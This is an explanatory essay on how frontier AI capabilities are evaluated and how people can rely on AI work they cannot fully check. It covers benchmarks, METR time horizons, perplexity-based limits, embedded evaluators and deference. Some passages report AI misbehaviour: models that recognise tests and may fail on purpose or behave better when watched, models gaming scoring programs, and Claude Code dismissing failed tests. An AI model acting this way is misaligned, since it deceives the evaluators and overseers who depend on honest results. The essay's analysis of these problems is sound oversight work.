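Failing a test that is easier than the threshold suggests that a model is below the threshold, unless the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time, or it failed on purpose. Developers can no longer make this argument once models pass the tests. Suppose a developer has 50 tests, all somewhat easier than the threshold. A model that fails half of them is very likely below the threshold. A model that passes all 50 could be just below it or far above it, because passing only shows that the model is at least as capable as the tests require.

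Tests can lose their usefulness quickly. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, separated models well in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. According to Understanding AI, a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the models then available solved 2 percent of its problems. A month later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2 percent.

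Developers also have a reason to prefer weak tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Pillay that companies face perverse incentives because "the less issues they find, the better".

### Trials, precaution and surveys

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's capability threshold for biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic thought this increase of about 2.5 times was too close to its threshold to be sure the model was below it.

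The trial hadn't shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold either. Building a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and the trial couldn't measure how much of the remaining work a novice would complete. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections it had written for models above the threshold, including stronger filters and tighter security against theft. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

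Under a precautionary rule like this, a developer acts as if a model has reached a threshold whenever it can't rule that out. The rule makes sense when the protections cost little compared with the possible harm. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance that a model is past the threshold, and the harm would cost 100 times as much as the protections, adding them is worth ten times what they cost. But as tests saturate, developers can rule out less and less, so the rule will apply to nearly every new model. A company can accept this if it has to add a filter, but if it has to stop training, it has a strong incentive to demand proof that the model is dangerous.

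Google DeepMind tries to get an earlier warning by setting an alert threshold below each capability threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it hadn't reached the capability threshold. The alert gives the developer time to prepare, unless a new model passes both thresholds at once.

Trials can also measure how much a model helps experts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers tried to make the same training script run faster, each using a randomly assigned model. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anyone can check the result by timing the script. However, the trial compares two models on one task, so it can show that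 the newer one helps more, but not whether either has reached a threshold.

For some thresholds, the developer's own staff are best placed to judge. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools, and none thought it could. They used the model for the work the threshold describes, which no benchmark could reproduce.

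The sample was small, though. Even if the sixteen respondents had been chosen at random, their answers would be compatible with up to 17 percent of similar staff believing that the model could do the job. The respondents also worked for a company that wanted to release the model, and people can be wrong about how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that outsiders write the survey they would like AI companies to give their engineers. The company would then no longer control the wording, but it would still choose who answered.

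### When the tasks run out

METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, has had trouble keeping up with recent models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has this form:

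$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the system's 50 percent time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the system often fails, and it had too few. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But only five took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none took more than 30. In May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to measure above 16 hours, and METR added a notice that measurements in that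 range are unreliable.

If a system solves three out of five tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Running each task six times helps less than it seems to, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model solved about a third of them on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

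The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) reported that the curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Such failures flatten it, which lowers the 80 percent horizon but raises the 50 percent horizon, the headline figure. The limited choice of tasks also often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a measurement of 16 hours could mean anything from 8 to 32 hours.

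METR said that the same tasks could still have revealed a model far more capable than the publicly known ones. A rough measurement is enough to tell that a model hasn't reached a distant threshold, but a developer whose model is close to the threshold needs a more precise one.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had to judge Claude Mythos 5 without that precision. Before the model's release, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on it, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

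METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It based this judgement on the weaknesses it had seen and on results that were roughly in line with the trend from earlier models. Anthropic had also shared a small amount of additional evidence that supported this judgement.

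The argument from the trend is reasonable, but it is weakest when a model improves by more than its predecessors did, which is the case that matters most. The model's weaknesses were real evidence, but they showed only that it couldn't do the work *reliably*. A model that makes poor research choices one time in three could still speed up a company's research if its staff catch them.

By November, METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and the strongest models had reached a time horizon of about a working week. Faisal reports that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a little over three months after one model reached a 16-hour horizon, its successor would reach 30 hours, matching the longest of the original tasks. Test-makers also have to find out how long the new tasks take people, which means either estimating or paying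 a skilled engineer a week's wages for each attempt at a week-long task.

Better access doesn't always produce a result that others can check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America puts the estimated speedup at a factor of two. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

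### Models that recognise a test

Developers who rely on any of these readings assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

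A model that recognises it is being tested could deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, which would undermine step 2 of the argument for ruling an ability out. It could also behave better than usual in a test of its conduct. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model has done either, but the tester can no longer assume that a failure reflects a lack of ability. She can try training the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, though a small jump won't prove that it can't do better.

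Scores can also be too high if a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches its records for such cases, has several people review the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. The corrected scores can still be too high if the reviewers don't recognize some of these cases.

In *Expert Comment*, an article on the University of Oxford's website, Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez (2026) said that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. The article's full title compares the present situation to "flying blind". Two measures published within two months of the article still work when a system is better than the experts.

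### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 experts for comparison. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming skill did not affect the result.

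The comparison measured how efficiently the model and human experts used computing power for experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert's experiments had taken 230 hours on a chip, the model would have needed about 100 hours. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If efficiency followed that trend exactly, models matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

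Evaluators can measure how much computing the model used without understanding why it chose a particular experiment, just as they can count a chess engine's wins without understanding its moves. The scale also continues past human level, unlike an exam score, which stops at 100 percent. A future model could be five or ten times as efficient as the best expert.

TasteVal gave the experts and the models a question to work on, so the result doesn't show whether a model can find a question worth asking. It also had only eight tasks, and experts might do better with more time or on problems they had studied for years. When Baig and colleagues had models judge safety proposals, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A developer whose threshold concerns fully automated research would need evidence about how well models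 choose both questions and experiments.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Predicting the next word

Before an AI model learns to hold a conversation or write software, its developer trains it to predict text. This first stage is *pretraining*. The model reads a text in small pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text with $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its average loss $L$ and its *perplexity* are

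$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's average loss per token is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

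The text contains the answers, so a program can calculate the loss without an expert or a separate answer key. This works equally well if the model is far more capable than everyone at the company. The developer only has to make sure that the model hasn't already seen the text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. He reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which OpenAI measured on code from its internal software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

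In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. METR's reasoning about Mythos 5 could have missed this kind of break in a trend, although OpenAI's curve is not evidence about Anthropic's models.

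The sudden change might come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the change is an artefact.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They based the proposal on perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing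 each one. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Perplexity is an awkward way to compare AI with people, because models passed human level on it years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people and models predict the next token in ordinary text. The people did worse than even the smallest version of GPT-3, which could hardly do any useful work. Every later model has therefore been superhuman by this measure, including many that made mistakes a child would notice. A loss such as 0.76 can be used to compare how well two models predict text, but not to measure how far either is ahead of people at anything else.

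No one can yet say which abilities a loss limit of 0.70 would prevent. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out.

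First, loss does not capture the effects of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Kaplan compared losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines results from many benchmarks into one score and places models and benchmarks on the same scale of difficulty.

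| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz had made much the same point from OpenAI's graph, which shows that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

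Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model to look worse, whereas people gaming a benchmark normally want a higher score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite on any text with a Z in it.

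A developer could also cheat less obviously. Suppose it makes a model with a loss of 0.76 assign a probability of one in a billion to the correct token at one position in every hundred. Each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, so the average rises to about 0.96, nearly as bad as GPT-3.5's. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, then retrain the model a little to recover any hidden ability. They admit that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company switches to a different training objective for good technical reasons.

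Honest companies can also get different numbers. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 900, the same total loss of 900 gives average losses per token of 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but OpenAI and Anthropic each tested on their own private code, so for now outsiders can compare only how quickly each company's loss falls. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

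The third objection is that, under a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than further pretraining. They could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them, as Lorica points out. If the limit were later lifted, or one company broke it, models could then improve very quickly.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. He also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's first objection applies only to using perplexity alone, which nobody had suggested. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a limit. They argue that delay is valuable even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, and that companies could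 adopt an imperfect standard and amend it later. Their argument is persuasive if the companies would otherwise have no limit, but less so if a limit on loss would replace a better one.

Developers can't decide where to set a threshold from a measure of ability alone. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easily people can follow their work or catch them misbehaving. Kaplan wants to track models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents inside the company. Someone still has to decide how much oversight is enough, and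 when the company's own staff decide, they are also judging how much they might have missed.

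## Relying on work that cannot be fully checked

People often have to act on an AI system's work before they can check all of it. The supermarket analyst has to tell her manager something about the discount, and a hospital has to treat patients this week. Practitioners have proposed rules for these cases, including checking a random sample, asking someone with better access, deferring to whoever is usually right, or making a named person answer for the result.

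### Checking a random sample

Suppose the supermarket chain has 2,000 supplier contracts, and an AI system extracts the notice period from each one. The analyst can't read them all, so she reads 60 chosen at random and finds no mistakes. If the system is wrong on a share $p$ of the contracts, the chance of 60 clean results is about $(1-p)^{60}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

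She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system is wrong on fewer than about 5 percent of the contracts. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same answer. To lower the bound to 1 percent, she would need about 300 clean checks, which may be more than she has the resources to do.

The calculation assumes that she would notice every mistake. If she notices only half of them, 60 clean checks limit the rate of mistakes she can notice to about 5 percent, so the true rate could be about 10 percent. If she notices one in ten, the true rate could be nearly half. An analyst who had never heard of data leakage could approve 60 models in a row even if all of them had it.

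To estimate what share of mistakes she catches, she could ask a colleague to plant some. If the colleague alters 20 notice periods and she catches ten, she probably catches about half, although with only 20 planted mistakes the true share could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. A colleague might change 90 days to 30, whereas the system might have copied the clause correctly but missed an amendment that replaced it.

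An error rate also ignores the size of the errors. If a mistake in one particular contract would cost the chain a million dollars, a sample of 60 would include that contract only 3 percent of the time. She would do better to read all the large contracts and sample the rest.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

People mostly check the tasks they can, which tend to be the easy ones. Suppose a system fails 1 percent of 900 easy tasks and 30 percent of 100 hard ones. It fails 39 of the 1,000 tasks, so fewer than 5 percent of its answers are wrong. But for someone who uses it only for work she can't do herself, the relevant error rate is 30 percent. A random sample of 60 tasks would include only about six hard ones, and she may be unable to mark those.

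Beisbart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begins with AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 it won a competition among biologists' models by a margin that astonished the biologists. It has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions that scientists can compare with data are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction.

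That seems right if the next protein resembles the ones in the comparison. But some kinds of protein are far harder to measure than others, so the least data exists for those, and they may be the ones biologists most want predictions for. The enzyme model that Thomas criticised had a properly separated test set, yet its predictions for supposedly unstudied enzymes contained hundreds of errors.

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trusting a system nobody can explain. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust such a system if they have sound inductive grounds, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Baron's view is persuasive for ordinary decisions, since people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An explanation is most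 useful when the tasks change. An engineer who knows why a bridge design holds can estimate the load at which it will fail, but someone who has only watched lorries cross safely can't say much about a heavier lorry.

### Choosing whom to believe

A person who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably prefer one of two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence:

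- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals of the experts by others, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Novices usually can't assess experts' arguments directly, but Goldman thought they could learn something by watching two experts debate. If one rebuts every point the other makes and is never successfully rebutted, that expert probably knows more. Goldman was much warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. AI systems come from such a market, since developers train them partly on users' votes for the answers they prefer. A language model can also produce a rebuttal to almost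 anything within seconds, so an unanswered rebuttal from one is weak evidence of expertise. A specific mistake that a novice can look up, such as a formula with the wrong name, is still useful evidence.

Goldman used probability to work out what agreement is worth. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts accepting it. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

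$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose the first expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The first fraction is then 4, so her acceptance of a claim raises its probability from 50 percent to 80 percent. If the second expert is equally good and judges independently, the second fraction is also 4, and his acceptance raises the probability to 94 percent. If he repeats whatever she says, the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman showed that his agreement can add nothing even if he doesn't always follow her. For example, if he is 80 percent likely to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, the second fraction is still 1.

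A second AI model's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than an independent expert's agreement but stronger than a follower's. Suppose a claim accepted by the first model has an 80 percent chance of being true, and the second model agrees 90 percent of the time when such a claim is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. Agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the probability only to 86 percent. To calculate this, a novice would need to know how often the models err together, and Goel and colleagues found that stronger models tended to share more of their mistakes.

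Credentials mean less for an AI system than for a person. Someone who has passed a bar exam has usually spent years studying law and can reliably add up a bill. An AI system can pass the same exam and then fail at something any lawyer could do, so its score is weak evidence about work the exam didn't cover.

Goldman illustrated the effect of interests with a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use this kind of evidence about AI too, mainly to discount the scores that a developer publishes for its own product. Goldman noted that biases shared by a whole field are harder for a novice to detect, and models that learned from much of the same text may similarly share biases.

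Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging an expert. A novice can check some of the expert's past answers because they become obvious with time. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has fixed her car. A long run of such successes can't be luck when each question had thousands of possible answers.

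A novice can check an AI system's track record more easily than a human expert's. A juror can't find out how often an expert witness has been right, but the analyst can test a system on 200 old forecasting questions in an afternoon, provided the answers weren't in its training data. This test doesn't help with her discount estimate, because the discount's true effect never becomes obvious. Developers also replace their models every few months, and one version's track record may not apply to the next.

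*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, proposes abandoning the whole question. That seems too pessimistic for weather forecasts and car repairs, where records are plentiful, but may be about right for five-year strategies.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can't collect a track record for a model that its developer hasn't released, but the developer can give a few of them access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the evidence about its models' safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are meant to examine that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.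 Anthropic wants them to know how tests of AI can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR placed six people at Anthropic, which has no veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can redact confidential information, as it did in METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, but it can't stop METR from disclosing that it has done so. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

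The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By Goldman's reasoning, an evaluator that agreed with Anthropic regardless of the evidence would add nothing to the company's own assessment, so this disagreement makes METR's agreement about the overall risk more informative.

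Before the arrangement began, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally count as having a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

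METR's later disagreement with Anthropic suggests that these ties don't stop it from criticising the company, at least on a question where both think the overall risk was low. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public what it thinks of a model but can't stop Anthropic from using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

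Only a small group of people can test unreleased AI models, and everyone else has to rely on what they choose or are allowed to disclose. In November, Madison Mills of the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources about the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) summarises what they told her, including that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Sources who work together may have formed their opinions together, so their accounts could be much weaker evidence than those of two dozen independent sources. But the warning is more credible because employees who own shares would usually gain from a release.

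In a September column in Allen's *AI's black box* (2026), Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen complained that AI companies admit they don't fully understand what they have built and still face no required oversight. An evaluator embedded in a company can help the public learn what the company knows, but can't close the gap between that knowledge and what the company's models can do.

### When to defer

Suppose a clerk must decide whether each of 100 invoices is genuine. She is right 70 percent of the time, an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows the expected number of invoices in each group.

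| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clerk right | 63 | 7 |
| Clerk wrong | 27 | 3 |

The clerk and the system disagree about 34 invoices, and the clerk is right about seven of those. When the two agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time. If she knows nothing else about a case, she should accept the system's answer every time, which gives 90 correct decisions. If she insisted on her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, the total would fall to 80.

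To do better than 90, she has to recognise some of the cases in which she is right and the system is wrong. If she overrules it five times and is right four times, the total rises to 93. Recognising those cases may be difficult, since the people who used ChatGPT in the study by Fernandes and colleagues were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The clerk can't tell whether she or the system is more accurate from how often they disagree. If she were right 90 percent of the time and the system 70 percent, they would still disagree about 34 invoices. She needs a set of invoices that resemble the ones she will see and whose status somebody has established in another way. In many fields where a person can't assess the work, no such set exists. If she guesses her own accuracy instead, she will probably guess too high.

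Experiments on older systems suggest that people combine their judgement with a machine's rather badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worse than the better of them when that was the AI, but improved on it when that was the people. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gain.

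Those experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, and today's systems outperform people on many more tasks. If people still overruled systems that outperform them as often, losses would now be more common. But in the newer experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people made the opposite mistake and accepted an AI model's wrong answers about films. Always deferring to the AI would have worked very well for the invoices but very badly for the films, and the participants had no accuracy figure they could use to work out which situation they were in.

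A more accurate system doesn't always produce better decisions. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which greater accuracy could lower the performance of a human–AI team, because people struggled to predict when the system would fail. Suppose one system classifies 90 of 100 scans correctly, and all its mistakes are among the 20 blurry ones. A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time can take over the blurry scans and get 14 right, so the team scores 94. A second system classifies 92 correctly, but its mistakes are scattered, so the doctor can't tell when to step in and the team scores 92.

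Kulveit and colleagues therefore want developers to test people and AI together, at least before deploying a system. They accept that this costs more, and propose keeping quick tests of the AI alone for early screening. Someone deciding when to defer to an AI would find results from joint tests more useful than the AI's score on its own, as long as the people tested knew about as much as she does.

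### Working with wizards

In his advice, Ethan Mollick assumes that users often won't have such results. In One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards*, written when GPT-5 Pro was new, he describes giving that model his first major academic paper, which had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review. In less than ten minutes, it returned a detailed critique and pointed out a small inconsistency between two tables that nobody had noticed. Mollick confirmed the mistake but couldn't tell how the model had found it, or whether it had really done everything else it reported.

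He compares such systems to wizards, because the user makes a vague request, waits, and receives something impressive without taking part in the process. He advises users to learn when to use AI this way and when to work alongside it, to become good judges of finished output, and to adopt "provisional trust". The user asks whether a result is useful enough for the purpose, rather than whether it is completely correct.

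This is sensible advice, but users still need to know how often the system is wrong. Suppose a check costs $50 and would catch any error. If 5 percent of results contain an error, the check is worth paying for when an error would cost more than $1,000. If the check catches only half of the errors, that threshold rises to $2,000. A user who doesn't know the error rate can't do this calculation, although she can still see that an invented date matters less in a classroom exercise than in a contract.

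Mollick found no factual errors in the three pieces of work he examined for the essay. By the same calculation as for the 60 contracts, finding no errors in three pieces is compatible with an error rate as high as 63 percent. All three were also in fields he knew well. He acknowledges that a user finds out quickly when GPS sends her down a dead end, but may never find out that an analysis was wrong.

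A reader of the essay replied that developers choose to make their systems opaque. This reader can see Claude Code's steps on the screen and has often caught it dismissing a failed test as unimportant. Visible steps help with mistakes like that one, but Mollick had already pointed out that he would need to be an expert in many fields to make sense of all the steps.

### Who answers for the result

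When a result can't be fully checked, people often want to know who is responsible for it. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, argues that authors used to be the first referees of their own work. Someone who had spent months on a proof usually knew where it was weak and could answer questions about it. In September 2026, nine senior mathematicians wrote down the norm that authors should understand and verify their papers' arguments and take full responsibility for the content. They observed that people can now get arguments from AI without being able to do any of these things.

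Saunders recounts a simple model by Terence Tao of how AI could affect mathematical writing. In the past, a mathematician who had spent six months solving a problem would usually spend another month writing it up properly. If AI cuts the solving time to a day but the writing time only to three weeks, the number of solutions might rise from 100 to 5,000 and the number of careful write-ups from 90 to 500. Careful write-ups would increase more than fivefold, but 90 percent of solutions would lack one. The numbers are invented to illustrate how this could happen even if nobody became lazier.

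Editors can't rely on polished writing to find careful papers. Saunders cites a study of scientific papers by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in which more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of appearing in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers.

Saunders expects people to fall back on the reputation of the person whose name is on the work when checking it is impractical. Reputation can be good evidence in Goldman's sense, because it reflects a track record. But that record covers the person's own work, so it is evidence about an AI system's work only if that person checked it. Relying on reputation would also make it harder for newcomers to get a hearing.

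There is still a case for requiring a human name on the work. According to Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023), most social epistemologists hold that scientists who collaborate need to trust one another, not just rely on one another. A colleague can explain herself and face consequences for carelessness. People can rely on an AI system as they rely on a thermometer, but they can't hold it responsible in this way.

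Making someone responsible for work gives her a reason to check it but doesn't make her better at checking. Even if the supermarket analyst has to sign every estimate she passes on, she still can't tell whether the discount raised sales by 6 percent or by 1 percent. A signed statement of what she checked would be more informative. She could take responsibility for the eight weeks of ice-cream forecasts that she compared with real sales, and write beside the discount estimate that nobody has tested it, so that her manager would know to treat it as a guess.

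### Interpreting what machines find

Jack Clark of Anthropic has proposed a new field called "machine hermeneutics", in which people would interpret the discoveries of AI systems. Hermeneutics traditionally means the interpretation of texts.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined something similar in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000. His researchers are "metahumans", people made far more intelligent than ordinary humans by a gene therapy before birth. They share their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary people can't use. Human scientists haven't submitted any original research for 25 years. Some have left science, and others study the metahumans' work by deciphering translated papers, taking devices apart, or observing laboratories from a distance.

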